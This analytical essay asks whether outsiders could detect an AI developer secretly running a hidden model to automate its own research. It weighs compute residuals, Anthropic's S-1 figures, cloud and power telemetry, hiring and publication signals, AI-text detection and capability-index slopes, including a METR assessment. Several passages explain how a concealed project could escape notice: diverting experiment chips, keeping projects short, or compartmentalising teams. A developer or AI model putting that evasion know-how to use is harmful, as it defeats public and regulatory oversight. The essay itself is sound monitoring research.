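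Here is an invented example in which each ± marks a 90% range. Capacity is 1,000 ± 150 units, customer inference takes 400 ± 120, and known training and experiments take 450 ± 135. Then

residual = 1,000 − 400 − 450 = 150

error = √(150² + 120² + 135²) ≈ 235

The residual is therefore somewhere between −85 and 385. A developer can't use more chips than it has, so negative values mean that at least one of the estimates is wrong. The range is consistent both with no secret use and with secret use of 385 units, almost as much as the developer uses to serve all its customers.

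The example also understates the outsider's difficulty, because it assumes that capacity is known to within 15%. Epoch AI's estimates are less precise than that for four of the five developers in the table. Better satellite images would help only partly, because capacity is just one of the three uncertain numbers.

| What the outsider knows exactly | Residual | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 150 ± 235 | −85 to 385 |
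| Capacity | 150 ± 181 | −31 to 331 |
| Customer inference | 150 ± 202 | −52 to 352 |
| Capacity and customer inference | 150 ± 135 | 15 to 285 |

The range excludes zero only in the last row, and an outsider would need the developer's help or very skilled spying to learn both of those numbers.

Neither amount to be subtracted is easy to estimate. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, so its revenue is a poor measure of how much computing power it uses to serve them. Outsiders also mostly don't know how large a developer's models are or how much hidden reasoning they do before answering.

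Experiments are harder to account for, because most leave no public trace. An outsider can try to estimate how much computing went into training a released model, but has to guess how much went into the many small tests that came to nothing. The guess is usually based on the share of computing that the company has reportedly used for research in the past, which makes the method circular. If the outsider assumes that research takes half of capacity because the company's past figures implied it, any secret use within that half is counted as ordinary research and left out of the residual.

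Even a residual clearly above zero would have innocent explanations. Chips break, wait for installation, or sit idle at night because they are only needed for midday demand. A developer may also have bought too many. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic largely cannot cancel the computing it has ordered. If such a company's sales disappoint, it will have spare chips that it has already paid for, and it would probably let its researchers use them.

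### How developers divide their chips

The best-known split of computing between research and customers is OpenAI's. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that research and development used more of its computing that year than serving customers did, and that most of the research share went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of its models. By 2025, when spending had risen to $16.3 billion, the split was roughly even. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training.

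These are the newest figures that separate research from serving customers, and they predate the heavy use of AI agents that OpenAI described in September 2026. Training runs, failed experiments and a thousand copies of an unreleased model writing code all count as research and development in these figures. A developer could therefore raise the share of its research chips used for such agents from a tenth to more than half without changing the published split between research and customers.

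In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that research groups outside the companies could start by estimating how developers allocate their computing power. They also propose that companies track the capital share of research spending, roughly the part spent on things like chips rather than on people. Both measures would help track automation at a developer that cooperates, but neither would identify a hidden model with much confidence, because a company that simply runs bigger experiments also spends more on chips relative to staff. Chan and colleagues recommend reading their measures in combination.

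### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

In October 2026 outsiders got a new source of evidence, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company files this form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over serious misstatements in it, so its figures deserve more trust than a leaked memo from a competitor. The half-year figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third-quarter figures, which Anthropic added on 2 November, come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors.

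| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent twice as much on computing as it received in revenue. Unless it was serving customers at a loss, at least half of that computing must have gone to something else, presumably mostly research and training. Strong sales mean that this comparison no longer gives a minimum. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was 1.72 times computing costs, so serving customers could in principle account for all the computing.

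The expense covers more than serving customers, so, as Sacra points out, it doesn't establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the service itself. Without the margin, an outsider can't separate out research. Epoch AI considered margins from 40% to 80% when it studied Anthropic's 2025 accounts. If computing for customers took the remaining 20% to 60% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it would have cost between $3.4 billion and $10.2 billion. Out of a total of $9.9 billion, that leaves between nothing and $6.5 billion for everything else. This is residual compute again, measured in dollars, and the estimate is just as imprecise. It also covers all research and training, so hidden research, if there is any, would be an unknown fraction of it.

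Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, but Sacra's ratios imply that its spending on computing rose by about 78%. A company that had begun to move chips onto a secret project would show this pattern, but so would any company that ran short of chips in a tight market, so it is very weak evidence of anything hidden. Anthropic says it had to rent $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes how this turned a profit into a loss. Anthropic also cut its prices, which it estimates cost it about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its sales growth was slowing anyway. Spending is also a poor measure of chips, because a company that pays more for each one can spend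 far more without getting much more computing.

Anthropic's commitments for future years are even larger. Using a draft of the prospectus, Dina put them at $518 billion at the end of September. Five weeks later the total was $895.4 billion, but that includes leases that haven't started and contracts signed after September, so the two figures may not be comparable. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About half of the $895.4 billion is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion within a year. These figures show that Anthropic expects to need a huge amount of computing, but not what it will use the computing for.

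Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors can therefore learn from the filing's text that Anthropic intends to automate its research, but they can't tell from its accounts how far it has got.

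Suppliers' accounts offer a partial check. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that the companies selling computing to Anthropic report on it in their own filings, though they don't list the biggest arrangements separately. Nvidia told its investors that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful part of its revenue through the cloud companies that buy its chips. Such disclosures make it harder for a developer to lie about how much computing it rents, but a developer can hide a model without lying about that.

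### Would power use or a cloud provider give it away?

The thousands of chips training a large model work in step and pause together when they save their progress or wait for one another. Meta's engineers reported that this made power use at their data centre jump by tens of megawatts while they were training Llama 3, released in 2024. Customers' demand rises and falls more gradually over the day. Somebody with a good meter at the substation might therefore be able to distinguish a site devoted to one giant training run from one that only answers customers' questions.

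This is harder in practice because sudden swings strain the grid, so operators try to smooth them with batteries and software, and many sites mix several kinds of work. The public also doesn't normally have the meter readings. More importantly, telling training from inference wouldn't reveal a hidden model doing research, because that model would be running inference on the same sorts of chips that serve customers. It might flatten the daily curve by working through the night, when customers are asleep, but so would the discounted processing that Anthropic sells for jobs that can wait.

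A cloud provider can see much more than anyone outside the building. It knows which company rents each machine, how hard the chips are working, how much data passes between them and how much leaves the site. If the chips were busy producing text but hardly any of it went out to the internet, the provider might suspect that the developer's own agents were using them. It couldn't be sure, because text takes up so little bandwidth that even a busy service for customers sends out very little data for the computing it uses. Reinforcement learning, a common training method in which a model practises tasks repeatedly and learns from the results, also generates vast amounts of text that never leaves the building. If the provider can't read the text, it can't tell whether a model is doing research or grading its own practice answers.

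The provider knows most about customers who buy a developer's model through the provider's platform, because it handles those sales. Epoch AI estimates that serving these customers used only about a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

Anthropic rents computing from several companies, including Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave, so no single provider sees all of its use. Google and SpaceX also build competing models, so a rival may know more about Anthropic's use of chips than any regulator does, though contracts presumably limit what the providers can do with the information. A government could ask the providers for their records and combine them, which would give a far better estimate of Anthropic's capacity than satellites can. This would not work for Google, which mostly runs its AI on its own chips in its own buildings. Outsiders would need Google's cooperation, or inspectors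 and monitoring hardware, to see what happens there.

### How large would it have to be to show?

The best counterargument is that somebody would eventually notice a big enough hidden project anyway. If AI can do most of the work of AI research, a developer will want to run enormous numbers of AI researchers. To get the chips, it would have to give customers less computing capacity, shrink its known research, or buy much more capacity than its sales can explain.

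This is right in principle, but today's internal use is far below that size. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 people at OpenAI each spent $600 a day on agents, as its median researcher does, every day of the year. The total would be about $660 million, or 1.3% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said it would spend on computing in 2026. The real average may be higher than the median because of some very heavy users, but even ten times as much spending would be 13%, which is still well within the error on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity.

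In the worked example, the residual has to reach about 235 units before its range excludes zero. So a secret project that added to the developer's other computing would start to show when it took up nearly a quarter of the developer's capacity. As fleets grow, that share amounts to more chips. A quarter of a 5 to 6 gigawatt fleet is more than twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2024.

A developer could secretly divert considerably more than a quarter of its computing by taking chips from its own experiments, since outsiders already expect those chips to be doing research. It couldn't take them all, because AIs doing research need to run experiments too. But when about half of a company's computing goes to research, it can divert many chips before it has to take any from the half that serves customers.

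Beyond that point the signs would become hard to miss. The company would have to turn customers away, limit how much they could use, or keep buying chips while its revenue stood still. A chip shortage can also lead to rationing and higher prices, and strong demand had already raised rental prices by about 30% by May 2026. But a shortage wouldn't cause a company with a rapidly growing fleet of chips to serve fewer customers every quarter. If a developer secretly used most of its capacity for a year, I would expect investors and analysts to realize that something was going on, even if they couldn't say what.

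A project that lasted only a few months could be over before any accounts or outside estimates covering it are published. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts came out about a month after the quarter ended, and Epoch AI published its first tentative estimates for December 2025 in May 2026.

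## Can hiring, staffing and publications reveal it?

A developer whose AI did most of its research would need fewer new researchers and might publish less of its researchers' work. Either change could show up on careers pages, on LinkedIn or in journals. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI research automation with people from the leading developers, government and universities. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants suggested watching whom the developers employ. For example, a company that lays off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists may expect AI to take over the engineers' work soon, but not the scientists'.

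Toner and colleagues warn that this sign could come late. If AI took over the work quickly, a company might sideline people before it changed whom it hired or fired. They mark some indicators as especially easy to collect or especially valuable, but employment patterns are in neither group. They also don't estimate how often such patterns appear for other reasons, so the last column of this table contains rough judgements.

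| Sign | What it would look like | Innocent explanation | How common is that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer junior research openings | Adverts for new graduates disappear, while those for senior scientists remain | The company wants experienced people, or is spending its hiring budget on sales | Common |
| Flat research headcount, rising output | The same researchers produce more each year | More chips, and AI tools that the company openly uses | Nearly universal among leading developers |
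| Staff moved to other teams | Researchers reappear in product or customer jobs | Reorganisations and new products | Common at fast-growing companies |
| Fewer papers | Publications fall across most subjects | Commercial secrecy | Common |
| Silence on one topic | Papers on one method stop while others continue | The method failed, or the people working on it left | Common if papers on the topic were always rare |

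### Job postings

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examined the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Jobs helping customers adopt AI grew especially fast, from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's.

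Research's share of job openings can fall even if the number of research jobs doesn't, so those low research figures don't necessarily indicate secret automation. Jobs outside sales fell from 83% of Anthropic's openings to 69%. If Anthropic had advertised the same numbers of research jobs and other non-sales jobs in both years, the extra sales jobs alone would have cut research's share from about 14% to 12%.

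The number of research openings is also small. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, which made up 3% of its listings. That implies roughly 700 openings, of which about 50 were in research. A fall from 50 to 40 might only mean that one team had filled its vacancies. Denain and Hutcheson caution that adverts show which jobs a company wants to fill but reveal little about its existing staff. An advert for a research engineer might also lead to no hires, one hire or ten.

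Job adverts can reveal things that a company would rather keep quiet. Denain and Hutcheson read the descriptions of 15 OpenAI openings for a consumer device and inferred that it was probably portable, with a camera and its own AI chip. They could do this because OpenAI needed people with unusual skills. A developer that uses a hidden model for research doesn't need specialists like camera engineers. It may want people to build the simulated tasks on which models practise, but Anthropic already advertises such jobs openly, so an advert for one wouldn't by itself suggest a hidden model.

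Job adverts are also easy to manipulate. A company can recruit privately, or leave up an advert for junior researchers it doesn't intend to hire. xAI advertised 27 jobs preparing human data for training, whereas other developers tend to outsource that work or hire for it less visibly.

### Headcount and output

Headcount would be a better measure than adverts if outsiders had reliable figures. OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees in November 2025, according to an organisation chart from the news site The Information (Palazzolo and Muppidi, *OpenAI*). In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had about 4,500 and planned to reach about 8,000 during the year, with researchers among the new hires. But the July version of the chart still showed roughly 4,500 (Palazzolo, *OpenAI*).

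If OpenAI had hired steadily towards its target, it would have had about 5,900 people by then. Instead, its headcount seems to have stood still in the months before it announced its automated research intern. The more likely explanations are that The Information hadn't updated a round number or that OpenAI planned to do most of its hiring later in the year, but an outsider might also expect to see this if AI were replacing researchers. The total also includes salespeople, lawyers and other staff, so the number of researchers could have grown or shrunk a lot without changing it much.

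Other sources disagree on headcount by far more than the changes an outsider would be looking for. *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026), a page by the sales software company Unify, gave a total of 2,659 in April, about 40% below the figure in Fortune, yet listed 5,012 people in New York alone. Anthropic's stock market listing should provide better data on that company, because public companies have to report their research spending and usually give staff numbers. They don't normally report how many people work on each project.

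Even if outsiders knew exactly how many researchers a developer had and saw their output rise, they couldn't tell whether a hidden model was responsible. More chips could explain much of the rise. OpenAI's computing capacity more than tripled during 2025. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that research speed scales with computing capacity to the power 0.45. By that rule, the same researchers would have worked about 1.7 times as fast without any help from AI, provided research kept its share of the chips. AI tools that the company openly uses would account for another part of the rise. Outsiders can't estimate these two contributions accurately enough to work out how much, if any, of the rise came from a hidden model.

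Comparing developers might help a little. If several companies had similar chips and public tools, and one with a small staff kept outperforming the others, it would deserve a closer look, though it might just have better researchers.

Moves between teams are even harder to interpret. According to The Information's chart, many of OpenAI's senior technical and research leaders have left in recent years, so a change in who leads a research team is routine. And if a developer gave the hidden model to a small, compartmentalised team and left everyone else in place, there might be no unusual moves.

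### Papers and patents

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which works with CSET, tried to track the research, inventions and staff of hundreds of companies together in its *Private-Sector AI Indicators*. ETO credited a paper to a company if an author listed the company as an affiliation, and it sorted papers into subjects such as large language models and AI safety. It counted all patent applications for one invention as a single patent. For staff numbers, it used public LinkedIn profiles, which the data company Revelio Labs had sorted into 1,000 kinds of job.

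Categories such as "AI worker" and "large language models" are too broad to show many of the relevant changes. A researcher who moved from training new models to improving an existing product might well still be counted as an "AI worker". A halt in papers on one training method could easily go unnoticed in the total for large language models.

ETO warns that companies don't publish all their research or patent all their inventions, and that some of their staff have no public profile. Patent offices often release applications months or years after companies file them, so ETO's measure of recent patent growth typically covers a period three to six years in the past. In the last version, from October 2025, that would be roughly 2019 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. The staff figures stopped in late 2024, and ETO archived the whole dataset in May 2026, so it can't show how publishing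 changed during 2026.

An up-to-date count of papers would still be hard to interpret, because automation could raise or lower the number. Human researchers want publications for their careers, so replacing them with AI might mean fewer papers. But AI also makes papers much quicker to write. Patents are an even worse guide, because an application normally becomes public only after 18 months. A developer that wanted to protect a new training method would also have good reason to keep it as a trade secret instead of patenting it, whether a person or a hidden model had invented it.

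Leading developers were also leaving the most useful details out of their publications years ago. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, omitted the model's size, its training data and the hardware used to train it, and cited competition and safety as reasons. Withholding such details is normal practice for OpenAI, so a failure to explain how it trained its latest model wouldn't by itself suggest that it was secretly using AI for its research.

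### The fission papers that stopped

Missing papers once revealed secret work on the atomic bomb. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by anything. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, most Soviet physicists turned to war work. Flyorov trained as an air force engineer but kept trying to follow uranium research in his spare time. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were trying to build an atomic bomb.

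He was right about the Americans. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that some physicists had been trying to restrict knowledge of chain reactions since the spring of 1939. American journals later held back papers on fission. APS News (2024) describes a March 1946 letter in which John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, forwarded for publication articles and short reports that their authors had voluntarily withheld during the war. Tate listed 18 of the short reports.

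Flyorov's inference worked because physicists had been publishing so much on fission. A review article in January 1940 cited nearly a hundred papers from the twelve months after the discovery. Suppose that a quarter of these had appeared in American journals, or about two a month. If papers arrive independently of one another, the chance of seeing none for six months is e⁻¹², or about 1 in 160,000, so the gap needed another explanation. Papers in other areas of physics kept appearing, which weakened the most obvious innocent explanation, that American physicists had left for other war work, as Soviet physicists had.

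Suppose that an AI developer usually publishes two papers a year on a particular training method. An outsider would expect one paper in six months, and the chance of seeing none is e⁻¹, or 37%. Even if a developer with something to hide would always stop publishing, six months of silence would be only 1 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.7, times as likely from that developer as from one with nothing to hide. The ratio falls further once the outsider allows for other explanations, such as a method that didn't work or a researcher who changed jobs. Flyorov could also look at a whole country's physicists, most of whom would normally have published, whereas one company's researchers need their employer's permission to publish.

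Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a secret project existed, but not how large it was or how far it had progressed. Outsiders already know that AI developers have unreleased models, so they would learn little from a similar silence today.

It is also doubtful that Flerov's discovery changed much. He wrote to his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of wartime science and, in April 1942, to Stalin. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, it is unclear whether the letter to Stalin would have made a difference by itself. Stalin may never have seen it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

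Soviet officials could certainly ignore an argument from missing journal articles, because they had already ignored much better evidence. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway explains that a spy passed Moscow a secret British report in October 1941. It concluded that a bomb was possible and estimated how much uranium it would take. Moscow did nothing with it at first, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered work on a possible uranium bomb only in September 1942, after separate information arrived about German research.

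Silence would be more informative if AI developers published the same things on a regular schedule. If OpenAI published its figures on researchers' use of AI agents every quarter and then stopped, the gap would be more like the missing papers that Flyorov noticed. The company could still say, perhaps truthfully, that the figures had become commercially sensitive.

### Traces in text and code

Outsiders can also check an organisation's publications for signs that AI wrote them. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tried this on government documents in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*. They were inspired by the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1954 used share prices to work out that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium as its fusion fuel. Government documents are a sensible place to look because official lists of AI use leave a lot out. US agencies must publish such lists, but the Department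 of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 documents from ten sources, four American and six Chinese. They compared documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, with documents from 2024, 2025 and the first four months of 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, divided each document into sections, classified each section as AI-written or not, and calculated the share of the document it had flagged as AI-written.

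That share was close to zero for every source in 2021. By 2026 it averaged 7% across the Chinese sources (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%) and 5% across the American ones (1% to 11%). Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The share averaged 13% for China's internet regulator, 11% for its science ministry and 10% for *Military Review*, a US Army journal.

The White House science office showed no sign of AI writing, but the 2026 sample contained only five of its documents. If one in ten of the office's documents had included AI text, a sample of five would contain none of those documents 59% of the time. The detector's results also call for caution because Pangram helped to fund the study, independent evidence of its accuracy in Chinese is limited, and rewording can prevent such detectors from recognizing AI text.

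The method can show that an AI model probably wrote a passage, but not yet which model. Atkinson and O'Bryan consider identifying the model, or at least its family, the most important improvement. Even with that improvement, the method might not expose a hidden model. A classifier learns a model's style from labelled examples of its writing, and outsiders have none from a model they don't know about. At best, they might find text that looked AI-written but matched no publicly available model. A person's edits or a customised version of a public model could also produce such text.

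Finding AI-written text would also mean much less at an AI developer than at a ministry. People expect OpenAI's staff to use AI when they write, so AI text in a company blog post barely changes the odds that the company has a secret model. Internal documents like research notes and experiment logs would show what such a model was doing, but outsiders don't see them.

Public code provides limited evidence of a hidden model. AI developers' employees contribute to public software projects, and some coding tools label the code they write. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a line naming Claude as co-author when it records a change, unless users switch this off. Counting these lines gives a rough minimum for how much AI-written code an organisation contributes to public projects. But a company hiding a model would be unlikely to leave the model's name in the label. Without a label, it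 is difficult to tell which model wrote a piece of code, because programmers edit what models produce and automatic formatting tools remove many differences in style.

Public projects are also a poor sample of the code a developer's AI writes. Anthropic's figure for AI-written code covers its own codebase, which outsiders can't inspect. A model could write all the software for training its successor without changing any public code.

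What the code achieves may reveal more than its style. If a developer's employees suddenly began fixing old, difficult flaws in public software much faster than any released model could find them, a hidden model would be one plausible explanation. But the employees might also be excellent programmers using a released model with an unusually large computing budget, so outsiders would need to test whether a released model could do the same.

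## Can the pace of model improvement reveal it?

A developer that uses a hidden model to speed up its research should produce better models sooner. If its products start improving twice as fast as before, outsiders could suspect that something new is driving the research, regardless of what its job listings suggest. Outsiders can also test the products themselves rather than rely on the developer's claims about their quality.

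### How to measure a change of pace

Single tests show long trends poorly because early models fail nearly every question and later ones get nearly every question right. A capability index combines the results of many tests into one score. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores about 130 on the ECI, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 150.

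Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the arithmetic behind a similar index for mathematics. Each model has an ability, θ. Each question has a difficulty, *b*, and a sharpness, *a*, which measures how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

and a computer looks for the values that best match all the recorded answers. When *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty gets it right half the time, and a model one unit better gets it right 73% of the time. Easy questions reveal much less. A model four units above the difficulty scores 98% and one five units above scores 99%, so the index needs a steady supply of harder questions. That is one reason to worry about the finding by Kinniment and colleagues that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting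 harder to measure, even in public models.

Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, partly from internal tests. AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, but Anthropic can calculate them for models it has never released.

AI secretly doing research would change the slope of an index of model capability, which is the number of points the index gains each month. If the slope doubled, a year would bring the progress that used to take two. That wouldn't mean the models were twice as clever, because the points are arbitrary units.

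Outsiders would be slow to notice a faster pace of improvement. Suppose that a capability index has been gaining 1 point a month, that individual models typically land 4 points above or below the trend, and that hidden AI then doubles the pace to 2 points a month. After one month, the new trend is only 1 point above the old one, well within the usual scatter. The gap takes eight months to reach 8 points, or twice the usual scatter, which is a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

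If there are enough new models, an analyst who fits a line to all of them can do better than one who looks only at the latest. The estimated increase in slope reaches twice its standard error after six months if a model is released every month, and after nine months if one is released every three months. Both figures assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and when it ended.

These inputs are close to real ones. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put its progress at 15.5 points a year (1.3 a month) before Claude Opus 4.5, its November 2025 model, and 28.8 points a year (2.4 a month) from then on. The right figure for scatter is less clear. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and models also differ for reasons other than measurement error. If the scatter were only 2 points, the eight months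 would shrink to four.

The hidden model also has to do some useful research before any of this begins, and the developer then has to train and release a successor. If training takes three months and the developer holds the finished model for another three, the eight months become fourteen.

### Speed-ups that needed no hidden researchers

Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. The length of the tasks that models can complete, which METR measures separately, began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

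Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to the reinforcement learning that developers use to train them. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast.

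Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, so AI doing research can't have contributed much to the near-doubling of the slope. Treating that change as proof of a hidden AI workforce would have raised a false alarm.

The best available score can also start rising faster when no developer has sped up. Suppose that one company's models start at 100 and gain a point a month, while another's start at 90 and gain two. After ten months the second company takes the lead, and the best score then rises twice as fast. Revenue growth has sped up in the same way. Sales at the leading companies, leaving out Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold,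 so the total sped up as Anthropic's share grew. An outsider looking for hidden use should therefore track each developer separately, though this leaves fewer models for fitting each trend.

### The Mythos jump

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of one developer's models suddenly getting better. On Anthropic's chart, it is roughly eight points above Opus 4.6, which the company had released two months earlier. At the previous pace, that gain would have taken about six months.

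A single jump can establish little about a trend, as Anthropic's own analysis shows. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the new, steeper line starts at Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6. Both estimates use the same underlying scores, but the second depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

Anthropic denied that AI had caused the jump. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and concluded that they had worked without significant help from the models of the time. It said this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would be useful to competitors, so outsiders couldn't check its explanation.

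There were other possible explanations. The model might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period, or it might simply have built a bigger model. Leaked material described Mythos as the first of a new tier above Opus. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train it. That is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict for a leading model, but it could have been a big step up for Anthropic if its earlier models were below the trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend in capabilities. This fits a one-off gain from size better than a speedup in all of Anthropic's research.

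Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. Developers train their models on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and the tests in these indices rely heavily on the same subjects. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one measure, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on that sort of task. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a change. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. According to its *Our latest work*, none met the standard it sets for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores.

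### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR examined the question from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published its results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews.

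Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), had not asked to. For models that were never released, one of the most useful facts was the date most employees got access, because it let METR place them on the same timeline as the released models.

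Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though some members disagreed. The estimates vary a good deal with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
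| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| True values that would not surprise METR | about 1.3 to 3 times |

The 95% interval understates the overall uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

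METR suggests two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are misleading and the true speed-up would still be roughly 1.9.

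The baseline period starts in March 2024, at about the time of the earlier acceleration in the public index, so it already includes most of the shift to reasoning models. That shift is therefore a poor explanation for a second doubling.

METR was only partly independent of Anthropic. It took no payment and controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could decline requests for data and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

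### Why the slope doesn't identify the cause

If the index rises faster, some input to research has increased or become more effective. The cause could be more chips, more or better researchers, a lucky discovery or AI. METR could distinguish some of these causes because it had internal data. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that factors other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

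That last figure is a subjective judgement with wide margins of error, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas because AI did the work. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI has added 0.8 times the original pace. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times the original, which METR would also not find surprising, the same share comes to only 0.24. So even with METR's access, AI's contribution could be anything from a modest improvement to most of the company's progress.

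Working backwards from the slope to how heavily a developer uses AI is harder still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows the steps. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Progress in AI comes partly from using more computing to train models and partly from better methods, which make each chip go further. If the growth in training compute hasn't changed, better methods have to account for the whole speed-up. Call computing's original share of progress *s*. To double the total, progress in methods has to become

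(2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. That is 2.5 times if computing originally supplied a third of progress, and 3 times if it supplied half, which matches the range Cotra gives.

Progress in methods depends on both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so for methods to improve faster by some factor, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused, and squaring it gives 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls in October, although METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

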